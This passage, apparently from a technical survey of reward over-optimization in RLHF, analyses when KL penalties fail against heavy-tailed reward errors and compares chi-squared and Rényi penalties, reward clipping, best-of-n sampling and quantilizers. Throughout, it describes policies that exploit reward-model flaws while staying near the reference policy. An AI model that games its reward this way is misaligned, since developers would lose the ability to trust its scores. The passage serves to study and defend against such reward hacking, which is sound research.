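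| Threshold t | Probability above t under π0 | Probability after the change | Density ratio above t | Average reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | – | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁵ | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 10⁹ | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 10¹³ | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The KL divergence falls even as the density ratio rises, because KL averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's outputs. At t = 1,000,000, the extreme outputs are ten trillion times more likely than under the reference policy. But the logarithm of ten trillion is only 30, and it enters the average for only one in 100,000 outputs. The new policy otherwise behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so a tester who read 10,000 of its outputs would have a 90 percent chance of seeing none of the extreme ones.

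In general, the divergence is at most (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this bound goes to zero as t grows. For the power law, the bound is (c/t) · 3·log t. If c also grows, but slowly enough, the average reward rises without limit while the divergence still goes to zero. For example, setting c = t^0.2 raises the probability of exceeding t to t^(−0.8). At t = 10¹², this gives an average reward of about 378 and a divergence of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

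With an exponential tail, log(1/P(t)) equals λt, so gaining c points of reward adds about λc to the divergence, whatever the value of t. The penalty is β times this divergence, so the gain exceeds the penalty exactly when β is below 1/λ, the critical temperature found above. With a normal tail, the divergence added per point of reward grows in proportion to t, so at any temperature the penalty for making the most extreme outputs common exceeds the reward gained.

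### From reward to texts and true utility

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions over numbers to policies that write text. Kwa and colleagues treat text generation as adding one token at a time, with a reward that depends only on the finished text. They multiply the reference policy's probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and its probability of every other text by another. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and reference distributions over texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over rewards. A policy can reproduce the new distribution by choosing each token with its probability under that distribution, given the preceding tokens. Therefore, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence below ε.

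These policies need not have high true utility. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the reward error. Theorem 2 covers the case where V is light-tailed, meaning that the average of exp(s·V) is finite for some s above zero. For any such s, treating V as the reward and 1/s as the temperature gives

E[V] ≤ ( KL + log E0[exp(s·V)] ) / s

where E0 is again the average under the reference policy. A limit on the divergence is therefore also a limit on expected utility, and choosing a small s when the divergence is small brings the bound close to E0[V]. If V has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s gives

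E[V] ≤ E0[V] + σ · √(2·KL)

In the last two rows of the table, utility can therefore rise by at most 0.20 and 0.024 standard deviations, while the proxy reward rises by 15 points.

Corollary 1 combines these results to give catastrophic Goodhart whenever utility V is light-tailed and reward error X makes the proxy X + V heavy-tailed. It doesn't require X and V to be independent, but it does assume that their sum is still heavy-tailed. If X and V were both heavy-tailed, they could cancel each other, although Kwa and colleagues do not expect this in practice.

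The bound limits how far utility can rise, but not how far it can fall. Applying the same inequality to −V shows that utility cannot fall far either, provided very bad outcomes are also light-tailed. If they are heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence could have arbitrarily low utility.

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), an essay that grew into the paper, objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it is no worse than before training. One author replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing a skill entirely, and that training which leaves a model no better aligned than when it started is already a bad result for a developer. The baseline matters more than the choice of word. A reference model that only predicts text is fairly harmless, but the theorem does not guarantee that a more capable one would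 be.

### Which of these policies training would find

The theorems prove that the low-divergence policies exist. Kwa and colleagues caution that these policies are only one of many families with high penalized reward, and that training dynamics determine which policy a model reaches. They think reward and divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might allow utility to grow too.

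The power-law example supports this caution. With t = 10,000 and β = 1, a policy that produces outputs above t one time in a thousand gets a penalized reward of about 16.5, while one that always produces them gets an average reward of 15,000 with a divergence of only 27.6. A training algorithm that had found such outputs would therefore make them more frequent, which would increase the divergence. Theorem 2 would then place little restriction on utility, which would depend on the true value of the extreme outputs.

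Other objectives favor low divergence. One example passes the average reward through a function with an upper limit, such as a sigmoid, before subtracting the penalty. A policy can then approach the best possible value only by making the average reward very large and the divergence very small. By Theorem 2, every near-optimal policy has about the same utility as the reference policy, or less.

Developers may also adjust β to hold the divergence near a fixed value. Theorem 2 then limits utility, and Kwa and colleagues think utility will probably end up near its starting level. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severe each exploit is. For a fixed divergence, more severe exploits leave less room for frequent exploits or high-quality answers, and lowering quality reduces reward less than exploiting less often does.

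Suppose that, under the power law, a policy produces outputs above t = 1,000,000 in 1 percent of cases, at a divergence of about 0.36. Increasing the divergence by another 0.01 could add about 400 points of reward through more exploits, but at most 0.14 points through improvements in a normally distributed utility with a standard deviation of 1. This argument is about incentives, and a real training algorithm may never discover the severe exploits.

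### Why a finite set of outputs does not solve the problem

A real language model has finitely many outputs, so an optimum exists at every temperature. The infinite case still indicates where that optimum lies.

Take a power law with tail exponent a, so that the reward exceeds x with probability 1/xᵃ, and cap it at B. All the probability that lay above B, which is 1/Bᵃ, moves to B itself. The factor exp(r/β) multiplies the weight of this top outcome to exp(B/β)/Bᵃ. Ordinary outputs have rewards near 1 and, at a high temperature, keep a total weight near 1. The weights are equal when B/β = a · log B, so the top outcome dominates below roughly

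β ≈ B / (a · log B)

Intermediate rewards don't affect this result. Apart from a slowly varying factor, the logarithm of the weight at reward x is x/β − a·log x, which falls and then rises, so the weight is largest at the two ends of the reward range.

With a = 3 and B = 1,000, the threshold is about 48. Lowering β from 60 to 40 raises the top outcome's probability from below 2 percent to 86 percent, and the average reward from about 22 to about 980. The reference policy produces that outcome once in a billion outputs, so a developer who examined a million samples would almost certainly not see it.

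At a temperature of 40, the reward hardly affects ordinary outputs. A one-point advantage changes the odds between two answers by only 2.5 percent. A developer who wanted the model to prefer answers scoring 3 to answers scoring 2 would need a temperature of around 1, far below the threshold at which the extreme outcome starts to dominate.

Raising the cap B makes this worse, because the threshold rises from 362 at B = 10,000 to about 24,000 at B = 1,000,000. Any fixed temperature therefore fails once the cap is high enough. The effect of raising the cap is different for other tails.

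| Reward before capping | Target with no cap | Temperature below which a cap B attracts most of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with exponent a | Exists at no temperature | About B/(a·log B), which rises with B |
| Exponential with rate λ | Exists above β = 1/λ | About 1/λ, whatever B is |
| Normal with mean 0 and variance σ² | Exists at every temperature | About σ²/B, which falls as B rises |

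For the normal distribution, the target's mean σ²/β reaches the cap only when β is near σ²/B. With σ = 1 and B = 1,000, this happens at a β of about 0.001, compared with 48 for the power law. Raising the cap is therefore harmless in the light-tailed case at any temperature chosen in advance.

Clipping rewards or replacing KL with a stricter measure such as Rényi divergence, as Zhang and colleagues do, changes the problem being solved. A finite set of outputs does not by itself give comparable protection.

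### Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility

If errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, lowering the temperature can be safe without limit. Suppose V and X have independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_X². The likelihood splits into two factors:

exp( (V + X)/β ) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

The target therefore reweights utility and error separately. By the earlier calculation for a normal reward, expected utility becomes σ_V²/β and expected error becomes σ_X²/β. If the error has four times the variance of the utility, only a fifth of any gain in proxy reward comes from utility. This fraction stays the same as β falls toward zero, so expected utility grows without limit.

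In Theorem 4, Kwa and colleagues extend this conclusion to any independent, light-tailed V and X, provided V has no upper bound and the proxy reward is continuous. They conclude that expected utility under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The theorem as worded assumes only light tails, but it needs Z to be finite at every temperature, which holds for tails lighter than any exponential. An exponential distribution counts as light-tailed because the average of exp(s·X) is finite for small s. Yet with an exponential tail, the optimal policy exists only above the critical temperature, so its utility has no defined limit as β goes to zero. The printed proof is also incomplete, because its last step assumes the infinite limit it should prove. Under the stronger condition, the factorization supplies a proof. Expected utility is then the average of V after reweighting by exp(V/β)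 alone, and this average grows without bound as β goes to zero because V has no upper bound.

Almost all of the increase in reward can come from error even when neither utility nor error is heavy-tailed. Suppose utility V is normal with variance 1 and error X is exponential with mean 1. The target exists only for β above 1. Its expected utility is 1/β, which stays below 1, while its expected error is β/(β − 1), which grows without limit as β approaches 1. At β = 1.01, expected utility is 0.99 and expected error is 101.

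The factorization also shows how strong the independence assumption is. Expected utility does not depend on the distribution of X, so a capped power-law error would do no harm either, provided the cap applied to the error alone. This requires the few outputs with the largest error to include outputs of every quality. In a finite set, the largest error may belong to a single text. If that text's error is unrelated to its quality, the text is on average about as good as a random output of the reference policy, so concentrating the target on it gains nothing over that policy.

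### Selecting outputs above a threshold

Besides using a KL penalty, one can model optimization by drawing outputs from the reference policy and accepting only those whose proxy reward is at least t. Kwa and colleagues prove that the outcome in this model also depends on how heavy the tails are, which suggests that the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

Theorem 5 assumes that the error X and the utility V are independent and that V has a finite mean. X must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high value about twice as often as one error does, because a large sum nearly always comes from one large term. The tail of V must also be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t, the acceptance threshold. Under these conditions, expected utility among accepted outputs returns to E0[V] as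 t rises.

This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat far from zero. An output with utility v is accepted if its error is at least t − v. For a power-law error with tail 1/x³ and t = 1,000, an output with utility 2 is only 0.6 percent more likely to be accepted than one with utility 0, so selection leaves the distribution of utility almost unchanged. For a standard normal error and t = 10, the output with utility 2 is about 82 million times as likely to be accepted as the one with utility 0.

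Most of the proof deals with the remaining cases. Outputs with very negative utility are rare and need even larger errors to reach t. Outputs in which utility and error are both moderately large are rarer than those with one huge error. Utility alone almost never reaches t, because its tail is lighter than the error's.

Theorem 6 is the light-tailed counterpart. Suppose the utility V is independent of the error X, has a finite mean and has no upper bound. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, then expected utility among accepted outputs goes to infinity. An exponential error with rate λ fails this condition because the ratio is always exp(−λ).

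*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why the behavior changes at exponential tails. Suppose the densities of utility and error both fall as exp(−x^k). With k = 2, two contributions of 3 have a joint density of exp(−18), while a single contribution of 6 has density exp(−36), so a total of 6 most likely combines some utility with some error. With k = 1/2, the densities are exp(−3.5) and exp(−2.4), so the total most likely comes from one source. If one quantity has a heavier tail, it then supplies nearly all of a high score. Optimization can therefore remain useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, as in results summarized in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

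El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same kind of selection by asking whether the measured score still correlates with the goal among the highest-scoring candidates as that group shrinks. If the correlation vanishes, further optimization is useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If it turns negative, further optimization does harm, which they call the strong form.

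They find the following for errors that are independent of the goal:

- For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the expected goal rises and then stays on a plateau. Beyond a certain threshold, the selected goals have the distribution that the reward-tilted target would give them at the critical temperature 1/λ, however strict the selection becomes.
- For a normal goal and a normal error, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly.
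- For an evenly spread goal and a power-law error, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to its value without any selection.

The harmful phase in the power-law case occurs because errors overshoot a higher threshold by more on average. With a tail of 1/x³, errors above a high value exceed it by half that value on average. A candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least t to qualify, so it overshoots by t/2 on average. A candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only t − 1, so it overshoots by (t − 1)/2. Among candidates that qualify, the worse one therefore has the higher expected score.

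Even a very good proxy offers limited protection when its errors follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such errors and an overall correlation of 0.99 between score and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent of candidates can already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 49 percent. These figures are not a general rule for choosing how selective to be, because for normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their rough limit for keeping a useful correlation is about one candidate in 50 billion.

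### When the error depends on utility

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these results. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that a proxy usually works in the situations that suggested it and fails in others. For example, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but misjudge one containing superhumanly clever manipulation. Such errors are not random noise added to quality. The essay's authors agree that the assumption fails in real life.

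*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the essay's technical sequel, proves that if error and utility are independent, selecting for a high proxy reward never lowers expected utility below that of a random output. A better output needs less error to reach a high proxy reward, so it is at least as likely to be selected. The sequel also gives an example in which error and utility are dependent and selection does worse than chance, even though the error averages zero at every level of utility.

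Making the error depend on utility can also remove the benefit of light tails. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise, so extremely good outputs are scored without error. A proxy reward of 20 is still much more likely to come from an ordinary output with a large error than from an output with utility 20, so selecting for high proxy reward keeps choosing ordinary outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected utility as 0, but it works out to 1, because outputs with utility near 1 need slightly less error to reach a given proxy reward. With independent errors of variance 4, expected utility would have grown without limit, so scoring the best outputs more accurately made the result worse.

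The reward-tilted target has the same weakness. In this example it multiplies the weight of the noisy interval by a factor of order exp(2/β²), while outputs outside the interval have a total weight of at most exp(1/(2β²)). As β falls, the probability of the interval approaches 1, and so does expected utility.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting more strictly for high scores drives the expected goal toward minus infinity. The goal is never positive, and its negative has an exponential distribution. At every level of the goal, the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its power-law tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse, so the highest scores come disproportionately from outcomes with very low goal values. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

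El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender system in which a user's tastes drift toward whatever the system has already shown. The score used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimates this drift. The score has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version with the highest score achieves only 986 on that goal, while the best version achieves 56,539. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that it isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

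Majka and El-Mhamdi examine dependence more systematically. They use "strong" more narrowly than the 2024 paper. The goal must fall to its lowest possible value, and a negative correlation is not enough. In their first case, goal and error are jointly normal, and the goal has the larger variance. Selecting for the proxy then raises the goal without limit, whatever the correlation between goal and error.

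When proxy reward U and utility V are jointly normal under the reference policy, the reward-tilted target changes expected utility by Cov(U, V)/β, with the covariance taken under that policy. Optimization therefore keeps increasing expected utility as long as U and V are positively correlated at the start. This result doesn't extend to light-tailed errors in general. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the correlation also starts positive and the tails are light, but utility stops growing because the two quantities are not jointly normal.

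In the second case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the error follows a power law overall, and large errors occur mainly when the goal is small. Selecting for high proxy scores drives the goal to zero. Here the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because each large error then occurs with an even smaller value of the goal. If the tail falls as 1/x², selecting scores above ten times the smallest possible error leaves an expected goal of about 1/100. If it falls as 1/x³, the expected goal is about 1/1,000.

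Dependence between reward error and true acceptability can also do harm when rewards are bounded and the output set is tiny. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious component. The target's effect on true acceptability then depends on how the spurious component varies with it. In a two-point example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive of acceptability before training.

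Kwa and colleagues think dependence is also the most likely explanation for a conflict between theory and experiment. The reward models they measured appear light-tailed, and light tails with independent errors should prevent over-optimization, but earlier experiments that trained against small reward models produced it. They suggest that outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also leave open the possibility that a better search might find heavy tails in the models they measured, or that the models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier-tailed errors.

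## Theory: changing the penalty, the reward or the reference policy

A policy can make rare outputs vastly more likely while increasing its KL penalty only slightly. Developers can penalize large density ratios more heavily, limit the reward, select outputs by a procedure that caps the ratios, or replace the reference policy. Each change can restore some kind of bound, but how much protection the bound gives depends on a setting that someone has to choose.

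### Penalizing the density ratio itself

In the power-law example, one policy made rewards above 1,000,000 ten trillion times likelier at a KL divergence of only 0.0003, because KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio and those outputs stayed rare. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio without the logarithm:

χ²(π‖π0) = E[ π(x)/π0(x) ] − 1

where the average runs over outputs from π. For the same policy it is about 100 million.

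The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, connects the two measures:

D_α(π‖π0) = log E[ (π(x)/π0(x))^(α−1) ] / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. At α = 2, the policy above has a divergence of 18.4. As the policy targets more extreme rewards, this divergence grows while the KL divergence shrinks.

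A limit on χ² limits the average reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E[r] − E0[r] ≤ σ · √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. For the power law with tail 1/x³, σ is 0.87, so no policy with a chi-squared divergence of 3 can have an average reward above 3. This works for a heavy-tailed reward as long as its variance is finite. With a tail of 1/x^1.5 the variance is infinite, and the construction that defeats KL defeats chi-squared too. A Rényi divergence of higher order can handle such a tail, since it needs only a finite average of |r|^(α/(α−1)), and that exponent approaches 1 as α grows.

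Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants:

E[r] − E0[r] ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · [D_α(π‖π0) + c]^(1/θ) + 2 )

Here C is the scale of the reward, and c depends on α and θ. At θ = 1/2, which is a heavy tail, the permitted gain grows roughly with the square of the divergence. The right side is above 2C even when the policy is identical to the reference, so the bound can rule out runaway growth but isn't useful for small changes. The bound also applies to the proxy reward, so a policy can satisfy it while its true utility falls.

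They also derive the policy that maximizes reward when the Rényi divergence may not exceed a budget ε. When the budget is not too large, it is

π(x) ∝ π0(x) · max( r(x) − t, 0 )^(1/(α−1))

with the threshold t set so that the policy uses the whole budget. The exponential has gone. At α = 2, the weight of an output grows only in proportion to how far its reward exceeds t, and outputs below t disappear.

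The three-answer example, where the exploit has prior probability 0.0001, shows how much difference this makes. If the penalty is β times half the chi-squared divergence, the optimal density ratio is max(r − t, 0)/β.

| Temperature β | Exploit under KL | True utility under KL | Exploit under chi-squared | True utility under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.23 | 0.09% | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.17% | 1.46 |
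| 0.1 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.4% | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.00 | 30% | 1.40 |
| 0.0003 | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |

The same β does not make the KL and chi-squared penalties equally strong, so the fair comparison is between their best results. The KL target's true utility never exceeds 1.30, while the chi-squared optimum reaches 1.99. Under chi-squared, the exploit reaches a probability of one half at β = 0.0006, and making it a hundred times rarer in the reference policy would lower that temperature a hundredfold. Under KL, the corresponding temperature depends on the exploit's rarity only through its logarithm.

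The last row is again the argmax policy, which Zhang and colleagues list as the first case of their result. Once the budget ε reaches log(1/π0(M)), where M is the set of top-scoring outputs, the optimum is the reference policy conditioned on a top score. For the exploit, the required budget is 9.21 for every order α. They consider this case rare in continuous problems, where the top-scoring set usually has probability zero. But a language model has finitely many outputs, and a flaw that gives a whole class of texts the top score can make the required budget small. With a chi-squared penalty, the optimum becomes exactly the argmax policy at a positive temperature, whereas the KL target only approaches it.

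At ordinary temperatures, the chi-squared penalty gives a much lower cap on the density ratio than the KL estimate does. The cap is 1 + (r_max − E0[r])/β, with no exponential. If the highest reward is 4 points above the reference average and β = 0.1, the cap drops from 2 × 10^17 to 41.

### From bounded reward to bounded error

The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a reward model's error can grow under a new policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the average reward error under the trained policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data, where χ² compares the policy's prompts and answers with that data. If the training error is 0.1 and χ² is 3, the average error under the trained policy is at most 0.2. For the power-law policy with a KL divergence of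 0.0003, the multiplier would be 10,000.

Tang and colleagues also examine clipping, a common practice that weakens the KL penalty. Developers estimate the divergence from samples and often clip each log ratio at a threshold τ, since a few extreme values can destabilize training. Clipping reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, and more data does not shrink the resulting error. It is also a poor choice when reward errors are heavy-tailed, because the penalty on an output stops growing once its log ratio reaches τ. With τ = 10, an output that has become ten trillion times likelier incurs a penalty of 10β instead of about 30β.

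Bounding the error is not quite the same as guaranteeing an improvement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do obtain a lower bound on true utility, and without assuming that error and utility are independent. They assume only that proxy reward and true utility have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. Measure both as deviations from their reference averages, in units of their reference standard deviations. The proxy is then ρ times the utility plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that has unit variance and no correlation with utility. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so

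gain in utility ≥ ( gain in proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, any gain in proxy reward beyond 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a gain in utility. The largest possible proxy gain at that divergence is 1 standard deviation, and it guarantees a utility gain of 0.5. Both sides of the bound are zero at the reference policy, so maximizing the right-hand side never leads to a policy worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee is hard to obtain in general.

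The theorem's weakness in practice is that using it requires knowing ρ and the standard deviations. Suppose one output in a trillion has a reward error of a million. This adds 1 to the variance of the proxy, which could halve the correlation. A developer who estimated these numbers from a million samples would almost certainly miss that output and use the wrong coefficient, even though the theorem would still be true.

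For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing policies by their occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions they visit, instead of by their choices in each state. In their simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step chooses similar actions but drives glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give a lower bound like theirs. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

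Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the glucose simulation, true reward (in thousands, higher is better) was −72.6 for the reference policy, −599 with no penalty and −73.4 with the usual KL penalty on actions. Penalizing divergence between occupancy measures instead raised it to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, so nearly all of the improvement came from the switch to occupancy measures and little from the choice of divergence. When they trained a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for true utility, the scores were 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, against 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs. The figure for each penalty also uses its best coefficient, which was picked using the true reward, so a developer without access to that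 reward could not have picked it the same way. To estimate the occupancy divergence, they had to train an extra network, a discriminator.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study errors that arise because people have labeled only a limited set of answers. They modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of preferred and rejected answers without training a separate reward model. They replace the logarithm of the density ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, which penalizes chi-squared and KL divergence together. They include the KL penalty because the optimum under chi-squared alone can give an output zero probability, which breaks the algebra that removes the reward model. For rewards between 0 and R, the density ratio at their optimum is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor.

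Given n labeled pairs, they compare the learned policy with any other policy π′. Omitting constants and logarithms, its true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most

√(C/n) + β·C + 1/(β·n), where C = 1 + χ²(π′‖π0)

β·C is the performance lost by restraining the policy, and 1/(β·n) is the performance lost by over-optimizing a poorly estimated reward. With the best β, the total loss is of order √(C/n). The learned policy therefore performs comparably to any policy that the data cover well, even if the same data cover other policies badly. Huang and colleagues give an example in which no β gives DPO a comparable result.

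The best β for this guarantee depends on C, which the developer does not know. The omitted constants include a factor of exp(2R), about 22,000 for R = 5, which comes from the standard model of how scores translate into preferences. That model also assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If annotators consistently prefer the wrong thing, neither more data nor a better penalty would correct the error.

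### Limiting the reward

Clipping rewards at a maximum B makes Z finite at every temperature, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. But clipping helps little if B is high. With a power-law reward capped at 1,000, the target distribution still put most of its probability on the top outcome at a temperature of 40.

Clipping the reward can make more outputs tie for the highest reward, but the target still converges to the top-scoring outputs as the temperature goes to zero. In the three-answer example, clipping at 4 leaves the exploit with the highest reward, so the target still converges to it. Clipping at 2 makes the exploit tie with the good answer. The limit is then the reference policy restricted to those two answers, which gives the good one 99.9 percent of the time. Clipping low enough for many ordinary outputs to reach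 the maximum keeps the limit closer to the reference policy, but those outputs then all get the same reward, even if some are better than others.

Squashing each score with a smooth increasing function, such as the sigmoid, preserves the ranking, so the argmax policy stays the same. But it can widen the range of temperatures at which the good answer is the most likely. The sigmoid turns the rewards 1, 2 and 5 into 0.73, 0.88 and 0.99, which leaves the exploit with little advantage over the good answer. As β falls, the good answer overtakes the ordinary one at 0.068, and the exploit overtakes the good answer only at 0.016. At β = 0.04, the exploit has a probability of 1.4 percent and true utility is 1.80. With the original scores, these crossovers were at 0.46 and 0.43.

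Clipping rewards is dangerous because extreme rewards are sometimes correct. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which profit is the right reward and financial returns are heavy-tailed. If the designers clip the reward, the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Whether clipping removes errors or information depends on what the extreme rewards represent, and researchers cannot determine that from the distribution of rewards alone.

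### Selecting from a limited number of samples

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy π0 and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can return an output x only if x is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n · π0(x). The density ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy therefore never exceeds n. This bound does not depend on the reward, so it holds for heavy-tailed errors, errors that depend on utility, and undiscovered flaws.

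The KL divergence is smaller still. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the known bound

KL ≤ log n − 1 + 1/n

which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Zhang and colleagues bound the Rényi divergence by log( nᵅ / (α(n − 1) + 1) ) / (α − 1), which is close to log n for large n. For the tails they consider, the gain in reward then grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). Even for the power law with tail 1/x³, which is heavier, the best of 1,000 samples has an average reward of only 13.5.

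In the three-answer example, best-of-50 returns the exploit 0.5 percent of the time and reaches a true utility of 1.98. Best-of-10,000 returns it 63 percent of the time, and utility falls to 0.74. As n goes to infinity, best-of-n converges to the argmax policy, so a large n does the same harm as a low temperature. But a developer notices having to generate 10,000 answers to each question, whereas lowering β requires no extra computation. Training can remove this safeguard. If a developer trains a model to imitate best-of-n and then applies best-of-n to the result, the cap on how much an answer's probability can be multiplied rises from n to n².

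Soft best-of-n, which Aminian and colleagues analyze, adds a temperature to best-of-n. It draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where β is the temperature defined above, not the inverse temperature in their paper. At high temperature it approaches the reference policy, and at zero temperature it is best-of-n. The cap of n holds at every temperature because the choice is still among n draws. As n grows with β fixed, the procedure approaches the reward-tilted target, if that target exists. Aminian and colleagues find that this smoothing reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

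### Quantilizers and the harm they allow

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed capping the density ratio directly, in work that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A q-quantilizer ranks outputs by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, keeping the relative odds of those outputs. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference distribution.

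The harm bound follows at once. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Since π(x) ≤ π0(x)/q,

E[c(x)] ≤ E0[c(x)] / q

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the average harm of the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times, even if the cost function is unknown. If the proxy never underrates an output, the reward error can be used as the cost. For a q-quantilizer, this gives the bound E[V] ≥ E[U] − k/q, where V is the true utility, U is the proxy reward and k is the average error under the reference policy. In the three-answer example, k is 0.0005, and the 0.1-quantilizer has a proxy reward of 2.003 and a utility of 1.998, exactly at the bound. It is the same policy that clipping the reward at 2 produced in the zero-temperature limit.

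*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other policy has a better guarantee of this kind. If the only limit on an adversary is that the average error under π0 cannot exceed k, the adversary will place all the error on the output with the largest density ratio. The worst-case loss is k times that ratio, and among policies with a maximum ratio of 1/q, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward.

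Carey also shows that the guarantee holds even when the proxy wildly overrates some outputs, provided there is a limit on how far it can underrate others. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in the reference policy's ordinary behavior can offset large hidden harms in the top fraction, so the average error looks acceptable even though the selected outputs are terrible. In that case, only imitating the reference policy has any guarantee.

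His experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than reinforcement-learning agents, which exploited the flaws. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. There were 380 demonstrations for pinball, so the top 1 percent would have been about four games.

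The cap weakens when an agent makes a sequence of choices. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to ten successive actions can make a particular sequence ten billion times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilizing to sequential problems, assuming that costs are independent. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. As with the other methods, someone still has to choose q, and the quantilizer becomes an argmax policy as q goes to zero.

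### When the reference policy predicts a trusted agent

These caps are multiples of the reference policy's probabilities. If the reference policy takes a harmful action once in 1,000 times and the proxy ranks that action first, best-of-1,000 sampling takes it 63 percent of the time. Developers train a language model's reference policy to predict what people write. It only approximates them, so it may give a small probability to things they would never do.

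*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that a policy can stay close to a good predictive model of a trusted person without staying close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The divergence from person to model is only about one millionth, so the model is an excellent predictor. But a policy identical to the model has an infinite divergence from the person.

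Their main theorem shows how an optimizer could use this gap. The reference policy is an idealized Bayesian predictor that has watched trusted people act. It averages over all computable hypotheses about their behavior, each with a prior weight of 2 to the minus the length in bits of the program that expresses it (a scheme known as Solomonoff induction). The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the people behave, and pick a simple event that has never yet occurred.
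2. Write a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event occurs and then follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Its program needs some number Δ of extra bits, enough to recognize the event, compute the reward, specify the reward to aim for and search for a policy.
3. Since the event has never occurred, both hypotheses have predicted the data equally well. The evidence cannot change their relative weight, and the second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
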